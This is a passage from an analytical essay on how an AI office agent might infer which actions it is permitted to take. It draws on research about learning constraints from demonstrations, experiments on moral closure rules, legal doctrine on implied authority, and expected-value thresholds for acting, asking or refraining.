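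Now suppose the three payments were picked at random from the file of payments made without a second signature, and that amounts are spread evenly up to the limit. The chance of any particular amount, to the nearest euro, is about 1 in 1,000 under the lower limit and 1 in 10,000 under the higher one. The three amounts together are therefore 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as probable under the lower limit, which is now 99.9% likely to be correct. In general, n independent examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ under a hypothesis h that contains |h| equally likely cases. A learner should therefore favour the smallest hypothesis that fits, and favour it more strongly with every example, which is called the size principle.

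To avoid false permissions, a safe learner chooses the smallest set that fits the examples, whether sampling is weak or strong. The size principle supports the same choice for a different reason, because the smallest fitting set is probably the right one. This reason holds only under strong sampling, where the examples are drawn from the permitted set.

The absence formula rests on the same reasoning. If deletion is permitted, some of the clerk's possible sessions contain deletions, so the probability of a session without one is only 1 − q. If she was following a vendor's script in each recording, the missing deletion would reflect the script rather than the office's rules.

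The result in the example depends heavily on the amounts being evenly spread. In a real office, perhaps 95% of the invoices up to €10,000 are below €1,000. Each small payment then favours the lower limit by a factor of only 1/0.95, and three of them raise its probability from 50% to about 54%. An agent that compared the limits by their size in euros, rather than by the share of invoices under each, would be far too confident in the lower one.

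People seem to make this distinction, at least roughly. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths found that adults learning simple rules of syntax treated missing sentences as evidence only when the way the sentences were generated warranted it. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, though not consistently. (Examples that a teacher picks to make a point are a further case, with their own logic.)

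### The cheaper route not taken

If the agent knows what the demonstrator wants, it can work out what she would have done without the rule. Suppose a clerk can clear a duplicate from a folder with one click by deleting it or with four clicks by archiving it, and she archives it. If all she wants is to clear the folder in as few clicks as possible, the probability that she would delete the duplicate if allowed (the use probability) is 1, so the agent can conclude from a single session that deletion is forbidden.

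*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds a method for robots on this argument. It assumes that the robot's designer knows what quantity the demonstrator was minimising, such as path length, and all the physical limits on movement. The program divides the space into cells and marks every cell on the demonstrated route as permitted. It then generates routes from the same start to the same goal that score lower on that quantity. The demonstrator would have taken one of these had it been open, so each must cross at least one forbidden cell. Finally, the program searches for ways to label the cells that satisfy both conditions.

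If a route is better than the demonstrated one, something on it must be forbidden, but if it crosses ten cells whose status is unknown, any of them could be the reason. The program can narrow this down by changing one point of the demonstrated route at a time. If the new route is better and differs in only one cell, that cell must be forbidden. To find all the cells that are certainly forbidden, the program assumes in turn that each is permitted and checks whether any consistent labelling remains. If none does, the cell is forbidden.

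Chou and colleagues show how much the shorter routes help identify a U-shaped forbidden region in a 5 × 5 grid. At the start, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, about 33.5 million.

| Demonstrations | Sets left, using permitted cells only | Sets left, also using cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Two cells remain uncertain, and every more efficient route that crosses one also crosses the other. At least one must be forbidden, but no further demonstration could show whether it is the first, the second or both.

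For a similar reason, demonstrations can't show that the interior of a forbidden region is forbidden. Any route into the interior passes through the edge first, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed out. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, the method can establish prohibitions with certainty only in the outermost layer of thickness Δx. A demonstrator who walks in a straight line also gives no information about prohibitions, because no shorter route exists. In the office, if forwarding a duplicate to the manager takes six clicks, the clerk wouldn't do it even if it were allowed.

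### The most likely set of prohibitions

Real people don't take the cheapest route every time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume that a demonstrator takes better routes more often than worse ones. A route ξ with reward R(ξ) has a probability proportional to e^R(ξ), as long as the constraints allow it. Let Z(C) be the sum of e^R(ξ) over every route that a set of constraints C leaves open. If C rules out none of the N demonstrations, their probability is:

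P(demonstrations | C) = Π e^R(ξ) / Z(C)ᴺ

If C rules out any of them, the probability is zero. The method looks for the C that makes the demonstrations most probable. The rewards in the numerator are fixed, so C can raise the probability only by lowering Z(C), that is, by closing off routes. The problem becomes one of finding the C that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out a demonstration:

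C* = argmax P(routes that C rules out), subject to C allowing every demonstration

Here P is the probability the routes would have without any added constraints.

Suppose a clerk would delete 70% of duplicates, archive 20% and forward 10% to the manager if she had no rules to follow. The agent watches her handle four duplicates, and she archives all four.

| Forbidden | Chance that she archives a duplicate | Chance that she archives all four |
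|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Forwarding | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Deleting | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Deleting and forwarding | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding deletion makes her behaviour about 120 times as probable, so it seems sensible to infer that deletion is prohibited. But forbidding forwarding as well raises the probability further, even though she would rarely have forwarded anything. Forbidding something that no demonstration contains can remove terms from Z(C) but doesn't change the numerator, so the probability of the demonstrations either rises or stays the same. If any set of undemonstrated actions may be a constraint, maximum likelihood therefore forbids all of them. Scobee and Sastry point this out and call the solution trivial. It is the same as default-deny, which the statistical argument was supposed to improve on.

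The problem comes partly from choosing only the most likely set. If the four sets in the table are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives deletion a 0.3% chance of being permitted and forwarding a 17% chance. The most likely set forbids both, so the difference is lost. It would also forbid the supplier email, which has a 43% chance of being permitted, because 43% is less than half.

### A stopping rule and two tests

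Avoiding the trivial solution requires limiting which sets count as constraints. Scobee and Sastry mention using a library of plausible constraints or penalising large sets. Their method considers only minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. At each step, it adds the constraint that rules out the most expected behaviour, then recalculates the expected behaviour. After i steps, the chosen constraints rule out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ times as much behaviour as the best possible set of i constraints would. This fraction never falls below about 63%.

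The program stops adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted routes have exactly the same frequencies as the demonstrated ones and grows as they differ. If the next constraint would rule out a share m of the routes still predicted, the probability of every demonstrated route would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and the divergence would fall by −ln(1 − m). Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so the program adds a constraint only if m is above about 9.5%.

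If each route is a whole session, m plays the same role as the use probability q, so the stopping rule amounts to a cut-off on q that doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Deletion at q = 0.1 just qualifies, and the email at q = 0.01 does not. If an action with q = 0.05 is missing from 1,000 sessions, it is almost certainly forbidden, but the program will never mark it as forbidden. An action with q = 0.2 qualifies after a single session without it, even though the absence formula, with a prior of 0.5, still gives it a 44% chance of being permitted. More demonstrations help only because permitted actions appear in them and are no longer candidates.

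The cut-off also moves as the program adds constraints. In the example with the duplicates, forwarding starts as 10% of the expected behavior and rises to a third once the program has forbidden deletion. The program then forbids forwarding too, unless the threshold is above 0.41.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9 × 9 grid, where agents moved from one bottom corner to the other by short routes. With 100 demonstrations, it correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway. The number of false prohibitions rose with lower thresholds and fell with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit was excellent but many of the inferred constraints were false.

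In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. The researchers had already used recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle to learn how people trade off distance. The program then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the cells it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty cells. A lower threshold could have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more empty cells.

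*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to robots with continuous movements by training a neural network to classify each step as allowed or not. The paper also adds a penalty that favours few constraints. Like the threshold, this penalty reflects an assumption about how many rules there are likely to be, which can't come from the demonstrations.

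### Other reasons for not acting

All of these methods need to know what the demonstrator wanted. If the clerk archives duplicates because she likes to keep old copies, archiving was her best option and is not evidence of a rule. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function because otherwise it is unclear whether a demonstrator was respecting a constraint or pursuing a preference. Recordings made without the obstacle, like Scobee and Sastry's, are a good way to tell the two apart, but an office would need recordings of the clerk from before the rule existed, and few offices will have them.

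The methods also depend on the demonstrator being good at the task. Chou and colleagues can allow for a demonstrator whose cost c is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible, by counting only routes that cost less than c/(1 + δ) as forbidden. In the example where deletion takes one click and archiving takes four, the inference that deletion is forbidden holds as long as δ is below 3. When the forbidden action would save less, the inference fails at a smaller δ. If archiving took five clicks and deletion four, the clerk's choice to archive could be explained by her using a quarter more clicks than she needed.

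Chou and colleagues tried a less strict version with people steering a car in a simulator. The program treated a route as certainly forbidden if its cost was below 90% of the cost of the driver's route. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a route was forbidden fell steadily to zero. The reconstructed constraint had the highest error in any of their experiments, which they had expected because the program could now mislabel some routes.

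Ignorance is harder to allow for than sloppiness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the clerk has never noticed the delete command and so won't use it however many duplicates arrive. Then (1 − q)ⁿ in the absence formula becomes 0.1 + 0.9(1 − q)ⁿ. After 30 sessions without a deletion, the probability that deletion is permitted is 0.12 instead of 0.04, and it never falls below 0.09 however many such sessions follow. A fixed habit has the same effect, because one person's sessions aren't independent tests of what that person would do.

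Adding demonstrators helps much more than adding sessions from the same demonstrator. If ten clerks each record 30 sessions without a deletion, and each independently has a 10% chance of not knowing the command, the probability that deletion is permitted falls below one in a million. If the same person trained all ten clerks and never mentioned the command, their sessions are hardly better evidence than one clerk's.

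Some absent actions were impossible for the demonstrator and not forbidden. Scobee and Sastry count both as constraints. In their example of a car, a speed limit rules out going above 100 km/h, while a weak engine rules out fast acceleration. For predicting what this car will do, the distinction is unimportant. For permissions it matters, because the agent may have abilities that the demonstrator lacked. The clerk's account might have no delete button while the agent's account has one. (The missing button could be evidence of a rule in its own right, if an administrator removed it on purpose.)

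An expert may also avoid an action because it is dangerous. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a cartoon in which the expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion can infer from the expert's route that it should avoid the lower bridge, without knowing why. This inference is right while the lion stays there. If the lion leaves, the agent will still avoid the lower bridge, and if the lion moves to the upper bridge, the agent will take the dangerous route.

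Finally, Scobee and Sastry's method cannot learn a rule if even one demonstration breaks it, just as such a demonstration misleads a default-deny agent. They name this as a limitation and suggest softening it in future work.

### More tasks and different goals

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, attribute many of the false prohibitions a learner infers to its having watched only one task. A demonstrator who always walks to the same door never visits most of the building, so the learner can't tell which rooms are locked and which just weren't on the way. Demonstrators who walk to other doors pass through many of the unlocked rooms, which shows that those rooms are permitted. None of them goes through a locked room, even when it would be a short cut, and that is evidence of a prohibition.

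The method alternates between two programs. The first finds the policy for each task that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The second finds a new constraint that penalises those policies as much as possible relative to the experts' behaviour. The first program requires each task's reward as input, and the constraint must be the same in every task.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze in ten tasks with different starting points and goals. The simulation let the robot walk through walls during training, so it had to learn from the experts not to. With data from a single task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning from each task separately and then combining the ten results also failed. Training on all ten together recovered roughly the right maze, and the robot matched the experts in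 rewards and violations. The test used the same ten tasks as training, so it doesn't show how the learner would do on a new one.

Kim and colleagues prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, an agent that learns from enough tasks will, on average, be nearly as safe as the experts. Identifying the constraint exactly is much harder. Their proof for that case uses a distinct, optimal expert policy for every combination of state and action, which would mean 648 policies for Scobee and Sastry's grid of 81 cells and eight moves. They argue that exact identification is the wrong aim, since an agent needs to know only about the places it will have a reason to go. In a single-task test with experts who made random errors, their method didn't recover the true constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the experts and earned more reward.

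*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) starts with something close to default-deny. Its method draws boxes around the demonstrated behaviour and forbids everything outside them. It then trains an agent to seek reward and drops each prohibition that the agent rarely tries to break. In a simple navigation example, this leaves only one of six rules. The reasoning is that a demonstrator had no motive to enter an unrewarding area, so her absence from it proves little. But dropping the prohibition switches the area to default-allow, and a new task might reward the agent for going there.

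Baert and colleagues tested whether constraints learned in one task work in another. In the first task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the second, it had to push a box to the goal. Constraints from the first task led to an average safety cost of 54.5 in the second, compared with 26.2 for constraints learned in the second task itself. Using constraints from the second task in the first reduced the safety cost from 27.9 to 4.5, but also reduced the reward from 13.9 to 0.5. Although the robot was the same and the surroundings were similar, the transferred constraints were too loose for pushing the box and too strict for reaching the goal.

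More recent work tries to do without known goals. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, a method for controlling robot arms, collect two sets of demonstrations for each task. In the first, the constraint makes no difference to the best route, so the program can learn the goal from them. In the second, the demonstrator has to go around the forbidden region, and the program uses the learned goal to work out where that region is. This is similar to Scobee and Sastry's recordings with and without the obstacle. It still assumes demonstrators who are close to optimal, and somebody has to know enough about the constraint to sort the demonstrations into the two sets. (CoCoRL needs neither known goals nor sorted demonstrations, but it confines the agent to mixtures of the behaviour it has seen.)

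*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from an unlabelled mixture of demonstrations by people with different preferences. The program estimates which demonstrations belong together, what each group wants and which states are off limits to everyone, and revises these estimates until they fit. The user must specify the number of groups. In a 6 × 6 grid, ten demonstrations came from a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither traveller had happened to visit.

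Over 50 repetitions of the grid experiment, on average, 87% of the tiles the program marked as forbidden really were, and it marked 95.5% of all the forbidden tiles. When it was set to assume a single group, these figures fell to 86% and 93.5%, well within the variation between repetitions. On a 5 × 5 grid, the program's error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' network. The single-group version also had an error of about 0.027, so most of that improvement probably doesn't come from separating the travellers' preferences.

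The program also learned that both travellers disliked water. Water was impassable in the simulation, so their dislike and the prohibition predicted the same behaviour, and the demonstrations couldn't distinguish between them. The distinction makes no practical difference for these two travellers, but it would for a third who liked water, because that traveller would stay out only if the program had attributed the avoidance to a rule.

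## Which default people and legal systems adopt

People also learn rules from incomplete evidence, and experiments show that they fill the gaps differently depending on how they were taught. Legal systems apply different closure rules to different parties. Researchers who study moral learning follow the legal scholar John Mikhail in calling default-allow the Natural Liberty Principle and default-deny the Residual Prohibition Principle.

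### Two rules about barns

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people who learn prohibitions would conclude that everything else is permitted, while people who learn permissions would conclude that everything else is forbidden. They found this pattern in several experiments.

*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) replicated the result with 80 adults recruited online. Everyone read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the other mice a rule book containing only two rules. Forty participants read rules that allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other 40 read rules that prohibited visiting either. Participants then rated whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).

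The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions, a difference of about three standard deviations. The paper gives a standard deviation of 1.08 for the prohibition group, but its test results imply about 0.76. With either figure, the effect is very large for a psychology experiment. When asked how forbidden the visit was, the two groups gave averages of 5.02 and 1.52. Neither rule book mentions the green barn, and the one with two permissions contains no prohibitions, yet most people who read it thought the green barn was off limits.

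Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red barn and the yellow barn. Their average ratings for a visit to the green barn were 4.02 for permissible, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, and 2.68 for forbidden, reliably below it. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer default-allow from obligations. But the standard deviation of the permissibility ratings was 2.27, close to the maximum of about 2.5 for that average, so many participants must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. They seem to have disagreed about the green barn. This matters for the office agent because task instructions are usually obligations. The instruction "Match every invoice to an order" specifies what the agent must do and leaves open what else it may do.

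Stegall and colleagues also told the story to 103 children aged 4 to 6, using "okay", "not okay" and "have to". Of the 34 children who heard permissions, 23 said that Marky may not go into the green barn, a result that just missed statistical significance. Of the 35 who heard prohibitions, 25 said that he may, and the older children were more likely to say so. Of the 33 who heard obligations, 23 said that he may not, whereas adults had tended to say that he may. No group had a majority who thought that he had to go in.

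*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which appears to be the completed version of this study, tested 120 children and found that those who learned prohibitions gave restrictive answers until age 5. The youngest children may therefore not be inferring a closure rule from what they hear. If they reject the green barn after both permissions and prohibitions, general caution about anything unmentioned would explain their answers just as well.

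The adults' answers may not be universal either. Stegall and colleagues suggest that Western individualism could explain why adults who were told about obligations leaned towards assuming they were otherwise free, and that adults in cultures with strict norms might treat a list of duties as a limit on everything else.

### Mixed rules and harmful actions

In an experiment with 93 participants, Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, also tested people who learned both a permission and a prohibition. The reported test results imply that this mixed group differed by about 1.7 standard deviations from the group that learned only permissions, but by only about 0.5 from the group that learned only prohibitions. People who learned both kinds of rule therefore leaned towards default-allow.

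In two other experiments in the same essay, with 114 and 49 people, only the participants who learned prohibitions answered differently from chance. The evidence that prohibitions lead people to default-allow is therefore more consistent than the evidence that permissions lead them to default-deny.

Nichols and Gaus found that people are less inclined towards default-allow when a new action could cause harm. A pure closure rule can't produce this result, so people also seem to consider what the action would do.

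Gaus and Nichols argue that default-allow is also the better principle for social morality in an open society. New circumstances keep arising, and people can explore them more effectively without first having to establish a permission. The philosophers Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo reject this general presumption of liberty. Gaus and Nichols understand their objection to be that the presumption exempts free action from justification but still requires it for claims of equality or justice.

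Default-allow also relies on a complete set of written prohibitions. Gaus and Nichols mention a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman couldn't hit it far enough. The rules at the time permitted this, but it broke an unwritten rule and caused such an outcry that the Australian prime minister got involved.

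### What a teacher would have mentioned

Nichols and Gaus based their prediction on pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a knowledgeable teacher chooses what to mention to tell the learner as much as possible. Some participants in the 2017 experiments explained their answers this way. One assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

This inference has the same form as the inference from an action's absence in the demonstrations. Suppose the green barn is equally likely to be permitted or forbidden, and a teacher listing prohibitions would mention a forbidden barn 90% of the time. If she doesn't mention the green barn, the probability that it is permitted rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. If she is listing permissions instead, and would mention a permitted barn 90% of the time, her silence lowers the probability to about 0.09.

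The teacher's one omission is as strong a piece of evidence as about 22 sessions without a deletion, assuming the clerk would delete a duplicate in one session in ten if allowed to. The omission is so informative because mentioning such things is the teacher's job.

Whether a teacher lists permissions or prohibitions is also informative. In an office where 17 of 20 possible actions are permitted, a manager who wants to be brief will list the three prohibitions rather than the 17 permissions. A learner who hears a list of permissions can therefore suspect that few actions are permitted. With one rule of each kind, it is less clear which list the teacher meant to be complete, so pedagogical sampling alone doesn't explain why the mixed group leaned towards default-allow. Perhaps people expect most actions to be permitted.

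*Closure*, a chapter of Nichols's book *Rational Rules* (2021), uses pedagogical sampling to explain where default-allow comes from. If adults mostly teach rules by listing what is forbidden, a learner has reason to think unlisted actions are permitted. People could then learn the principle from evidence rather than being born with it.

Brief teaching can also mislead. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that teachers favour short, relevant messages such as "Don't do A", and that learners may take these to mean that A is forbidden. It predicts that as people pass such messages on, a group will come to treat merely inadvisable actions as forbidden. For example, a manager might tell a new clerk not to email Harlow on Fridays because nobody there reads email that day. If each clerk passes the instruction on to the next, later clerks could take it for an office rule.

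### From stated rules to demonstrations

People responded to the two permitted barns with default-deny, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the invoice clerk's demonstrations, even though they also look like a list of permissions. Pedagogical sampling depends on choices that the clerk never made. She couldn't choose between listing permissions and listing prohibitions, because a recording of permitted actions can't show a prohibition. The lack of prohibited examples therefore doesn't suggest that few actions are permitted. She also didn't choose which permitted actions to show, since that depended on which invoices arrived.

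The inference is stronger if someone selects the demonstrations in order to teach. Suppose the manager picks 30 sessions from a large archive, and has a 0.8 probability of including a deletion if deletions are permitted. If none of the 30 contains one, the probability that deletion is permitted falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. In an unselected run of sessions where no duplicate arrived, the absence of deletions would be no evidence of a prohibition. Even when teaching, a careful manager might not show anyone creating subfolders because she thinks it is obviously permitted, so that omission would be weak evidence of a prohibition.

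The barn experiments don't test any of this, because every participant received stated rules. Stegall and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which three-year-olds saw a single action and inferred a social norm from it. Children can therefore learn a norm without being told it, but a norm about the action they saw doesn't determine whether actions nobody showed them are permitted. The experiments on sampling assumptions described earlier suggest that adults would distinguish selected demonstrations from incidental ones, but those experiments tested syntax rules and category properties, not permissions.

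To test directly whether people reason by pedagogical sampling, researchers could show two groups the same recording of a mouse visiting the red and yellow barns. They would tell one group that a teacher had picked the recording to explain the rules, and the other that a camera had been running on an ordinary day. If people do reason this way, the first group should be more likely to think that the green barn is forbidden.

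### Private persons and public bodies

Legal systems generally apply default-allow to private persons, who may do whatever the law does not forbid. In criminal law, the principle *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law") stops a court from punishing someone for an act that no law prohibited.

Public bodies usually face default-deny and can act only if the law gives them the power, because they spend other people's money and can force people to do things. But a list of granted powers can't mention every minor step, so the law adds some flexibility. In England, the Local Government Act 1972 lets councils do anything "incidental to" their functions.

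The courts have interpreted councils' powers narrowly. In the 1980s, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham traded interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. No statute forbade this, but the House of Lords held in 1991 that the swaps were unlawful because no statute gave councils the power to make them and they weren't incidental to borrowing.

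A legislature can also switch the default. The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils the power to do anything that individuals generally may do, subject to various limits. This changed the closure rule, though the councils' functions remained much the same.

### Implied authority and the three invoice actions

The law of agency is more flexible. An agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as the clerk acts for her employer. An agent may do what the principal has expressly authorised. She also has implied authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to the task, as long as she can reasonably believe that the principal wants her to do them. She can base that belief on the principal's instructions, what the principal has accepted in the past, and what people in her job normally do. The courts developed this doctrine for people and companies, but we can also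 use it to sort the three actions that the invoice software might take.

Creating a missing subfolder is the easiest case. The task includes filing each invoice in its supplier's folder, and the agent can't do that if the folder doesn't exist. Creating the folder is therefore incidental to filing, unless the manager has said otherwise.

Whether the agent may email the supplier about a mismatched amount depends on the office's usual practice. If accounts staff normally query such amounts, and the manager has seen them do it without objecting, the agent has implied authority to ask which figure is right. If all contact with suppliers goes through the purchasing department, it probably doesn't. Authority to ask wouldn't include authority to agree to a higher price, so an email that did both would be only partly authorised.

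Deleting the duplicate most likely falls outside the agent's implied authority. The agent has to avoid paying the same invoice twice, but it can do that by leaving the duplicate unpaid. Deleting it would make the folder tidier, but an act isn't incidental to a task just because it is useful. Deletion also destroys one of the principal's records. An established office practice of deleting duplicates could give the agent that authority.

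Unlike either closure rule, implied authority can treat the three actions differently, because it depends on the task's purpose and what the principal would reasonably be taken to want. The 30 recordings don't state these, so an agent would have to learn them from its instructions, from the office's usual practice or by asking. If it misunderstands the task, it will also misjudge its authority.

### Whether the law has a general closure rule

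Legal philosophers disagree about whether a closure rule is part of every legal system. Joseph Raz held that it is, and that the rule follows from the meaning of the words. On his account, an action is permitted if the law contains no conclusive reason against it, so the law has no gap on matters it doesn't address. If someone claims a right to a service and no law grants that right, a judge has to reject the claim.

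Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, argues that if "permitted" only means "not forbidden", calling an action permitted adds nothing to the fact that no law forbids it. This is von Wright's weak permission, and it doesn't oblige a judge to protect the action. Any such duty must come from a rule that an authority adopted, such as *nullum crimen sine lege* or Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, which expressly permits whatever is not prohibited.

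Navarro adds that civil law often has no such rule. In a dispute between two private parties, a right for one means a wrong by the other, so a default in favour of liberty would always benefit the party accused of causing harm. A judge need not refuse compensation just because no law specifically forbade the harmful act in advance. This seems right, and it fits the logical result that a consistent system can close either list. Raz's definition can't be used to determine which list a particular legal system has closed.

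Capps (2025) argues in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* that American law, at least, has enough closure rules to decide every case. One is the rule of lenity, which resolves an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If no other rule decides a case, the court applies the burden of persuasion and rules against the party who has that burden unless that party shows that its position is true.

Suppose a town forbids yellow houses and prosecutes the owner of a house whose colour is on the borderline between yellow and orange. If it is neither true nor false that the house is yellow, the town can't show that it is yellow, so the owner wins. Some philosophers hold that borderline statements are both true and false. On that view, the town can show that the house is yellow, so the town wins. The burden of persuasion leads to a decision either way, but who wins depends on an unresolved question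 about vagueness.

Critics reply that the borderline is itself vague. A house may be on the border between clearly yellow and borderline yellow, so the court can't tell whether to treat it as yellow or to apply the burden. Capps answers that the court only has to ask whether it is true that the house is yellow, and the burden covers every kind of doubt about that. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott tries to avoid this answer by denying that there is a borderline zone. He holds that in some cases we should decline to say either that the house is yellow or that it isn't. Capps thinks those cases are themselves a borderline zone.

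Even if Capps is right, the burden of persuasion works more like a policy than a belief, because it allows a court to rule for the owner without finding that her house isn't yellow. Somebody also has to decide who bears the burden. If the office agent emails a supplier, it is working under default-allow if the manager must show that this was forbidden, and under default-deny if the agent must show that it had authority.

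## Acting, refraining or asking when a mistake cannot be undone

After 30 sessions, the office agent estimates a 90% chance that it is allowed to create a subfolder, a 43% chance that it is allowed to email a supplier and a 4% chance that it is allowed to delete a duplicate. To decide whether to act, refrain or ask, it also needs to know the benefit of a permitted action, the harm of a forbidden one and the downside of asking.

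### Three options and their thresholds

Let B be the benefit of taking an action that turns out to be permitted, L the loss from taking one that turns out to be forbidden, and c the cost of asking the manager. Refraining counts as zero. Suppose for now that the manager always answers correctly and in time, so an agent that asks will take the action only if it is permitted. If p is the probability that the action is permitted, the expected values are:

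- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − c
- refraining: 0

If there is nobody to ask, the agent should act when p > L/(L + B). It needs to be more than 50% sure when the loss equals the benefit, and more than 99% sure when the loss is 99 times the benefit.

If the agent can ask, it should ask rather than refrain when p > c/B, because the expected benefit of asking, pB, is then larger than the burden of the interruption, c. It should act rather than ask when p > 1 − c/L, because the expected loss that asking would prevent, (1 − p)L, is then smaller than c.

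Suppose we measure everything in minutes of staff time. Each action saves 10 minutes if it is permitted, and a question takes 2. An unwanted subfolder costs 5 minutes to find and remove. An email that breaks a rule about suppliers, or a deleted invoice that the auditors needed, costs 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. (These figures are invented, but the conclusions hold for a wide range of others.)

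| Action | p | L | Acting | Asking | Refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a subfolder | 0.90 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Email a supplier | 0.43 | 2,000 | −1,136 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Delete a duplicate | 0.04 | 2,000 | −1,920 | −1.6 | 0 |

The agent should create the subfolder, ask about the email and leave the duplicate alone. Together these choices gain 10.8 minutes. Default-deny without questions gains nothing, and default-allow loses over 3,000 minutes. Asking about all three actions would gain 7.7 minutes, which is not much worse than the best policy.

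A larger L moves the boundary between acting and asking, but not the one between asking and refraining. If wrongly creating a subfolder meant a loss of 2,000 minutes, the agent would need to be 99.9% sure before creating one without asking, so at 90% it should ask. But it should leave the duplicate alone without asking, whether wrongly deleting it would lose 2,000 minutes or two million. Neither refraining nor asking a reliable manager risks the loss, so its size can't affect the choice between them.

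If a mistake loses 2,000 minutes and a permitted action saves 10, a question is most valuable when the agent is about 99.5% sure that the action is permitted. At that point, acting and refraining have the same expected value, and the answer is worth almost 10 minutes. The answer is worth less at p = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain about whether the action is permitted. An agent that stops asking once it is confident will therefore skip some of its most useful questions.

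Deleting a single duplicate has an expected benefit of only 0.4 minutes, too little to justify asking the manager a two-minute question. But if the answer would also apply to every later duplicate, asking is worthwhile once the agent expects more than five of them.

Irreversibility affects these formulas through L. If somebody can undo a mistake, L is what it takes to undo it plus any harm done in the meantime, provided that somebody notices. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, depending on whether the effects would fade by themselves and whether anyone could reverse them by trying. Reversibility also depends on who is available to help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they couldn't get out of alone, and to call for help if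 they entered one. In their example, a robot arm has pushed an object off the table and can't retrieve it. A person in the room can pick it up in seconds, so L is small while somebody is there.

### An approver who makes mistakes

The manager may not always answer correctly. Suppose she wrongly approves a forbidden action with probability e, but always approves permitted ones. Asking is then worth:

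pB − (1 − p)eL − c

For the supplier email this is 2.3 − 1,140e, so asking is better than refraining only if e is below about 0.2%. Even if the manager catches 95% of forbidden emails, the agent loses an average of 55 minutes each time it asks, so it would do better to leave the mismatched invoice alone.

If the approver can make mistakes, the size of the loss does affect whether the agent should ask or refrain. The minimum probability of permission at which the agent should ask rises from c/B to (c + eL)/(B + eL). If e is 1%, the agent should ask about an action with L = 2,000 only when it is at least 73% likely to be permitted. For an action with L = 5, the threshold is still about 20%.

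Wrong refusals do much less damage. If the manager turned down half of all permitted emails but never approved a forbidden one, asking would still be slightly better than refraining. The two error rates therefore shouldn't be averaged into one accuracy figure for the approver.

A second approver can help if the two make mistakes independently. Suppose the agent consults the second only when the first says yes. Asking about the email is then worthwhile as long as each approver wrongly approves less than about 3.5% of forbidden actions. If both rely on the same misleading summary of the email, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will help little.

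Whether an approval is wrong depends on the approver's authority. If the manager makes the rules about suppliers, her approval permits the email, but she may still regret it. The supplier might take the query as an admission that the office owes the higher amount, and the loss is the same whether or not a rule was broken. For such a manager, e is better understood as the probability that she approves an action she would have refused had she understood its consequences. The value of e in practice has to be measured, and users of coding agents are an obvious group to study.

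### What waiting is worth

Sometimes the agent can get an answer without asking anyone. If the auditors are going to publish their rules on keeping records at the end of the month, the agent can leave the duplicate in its folder until then.

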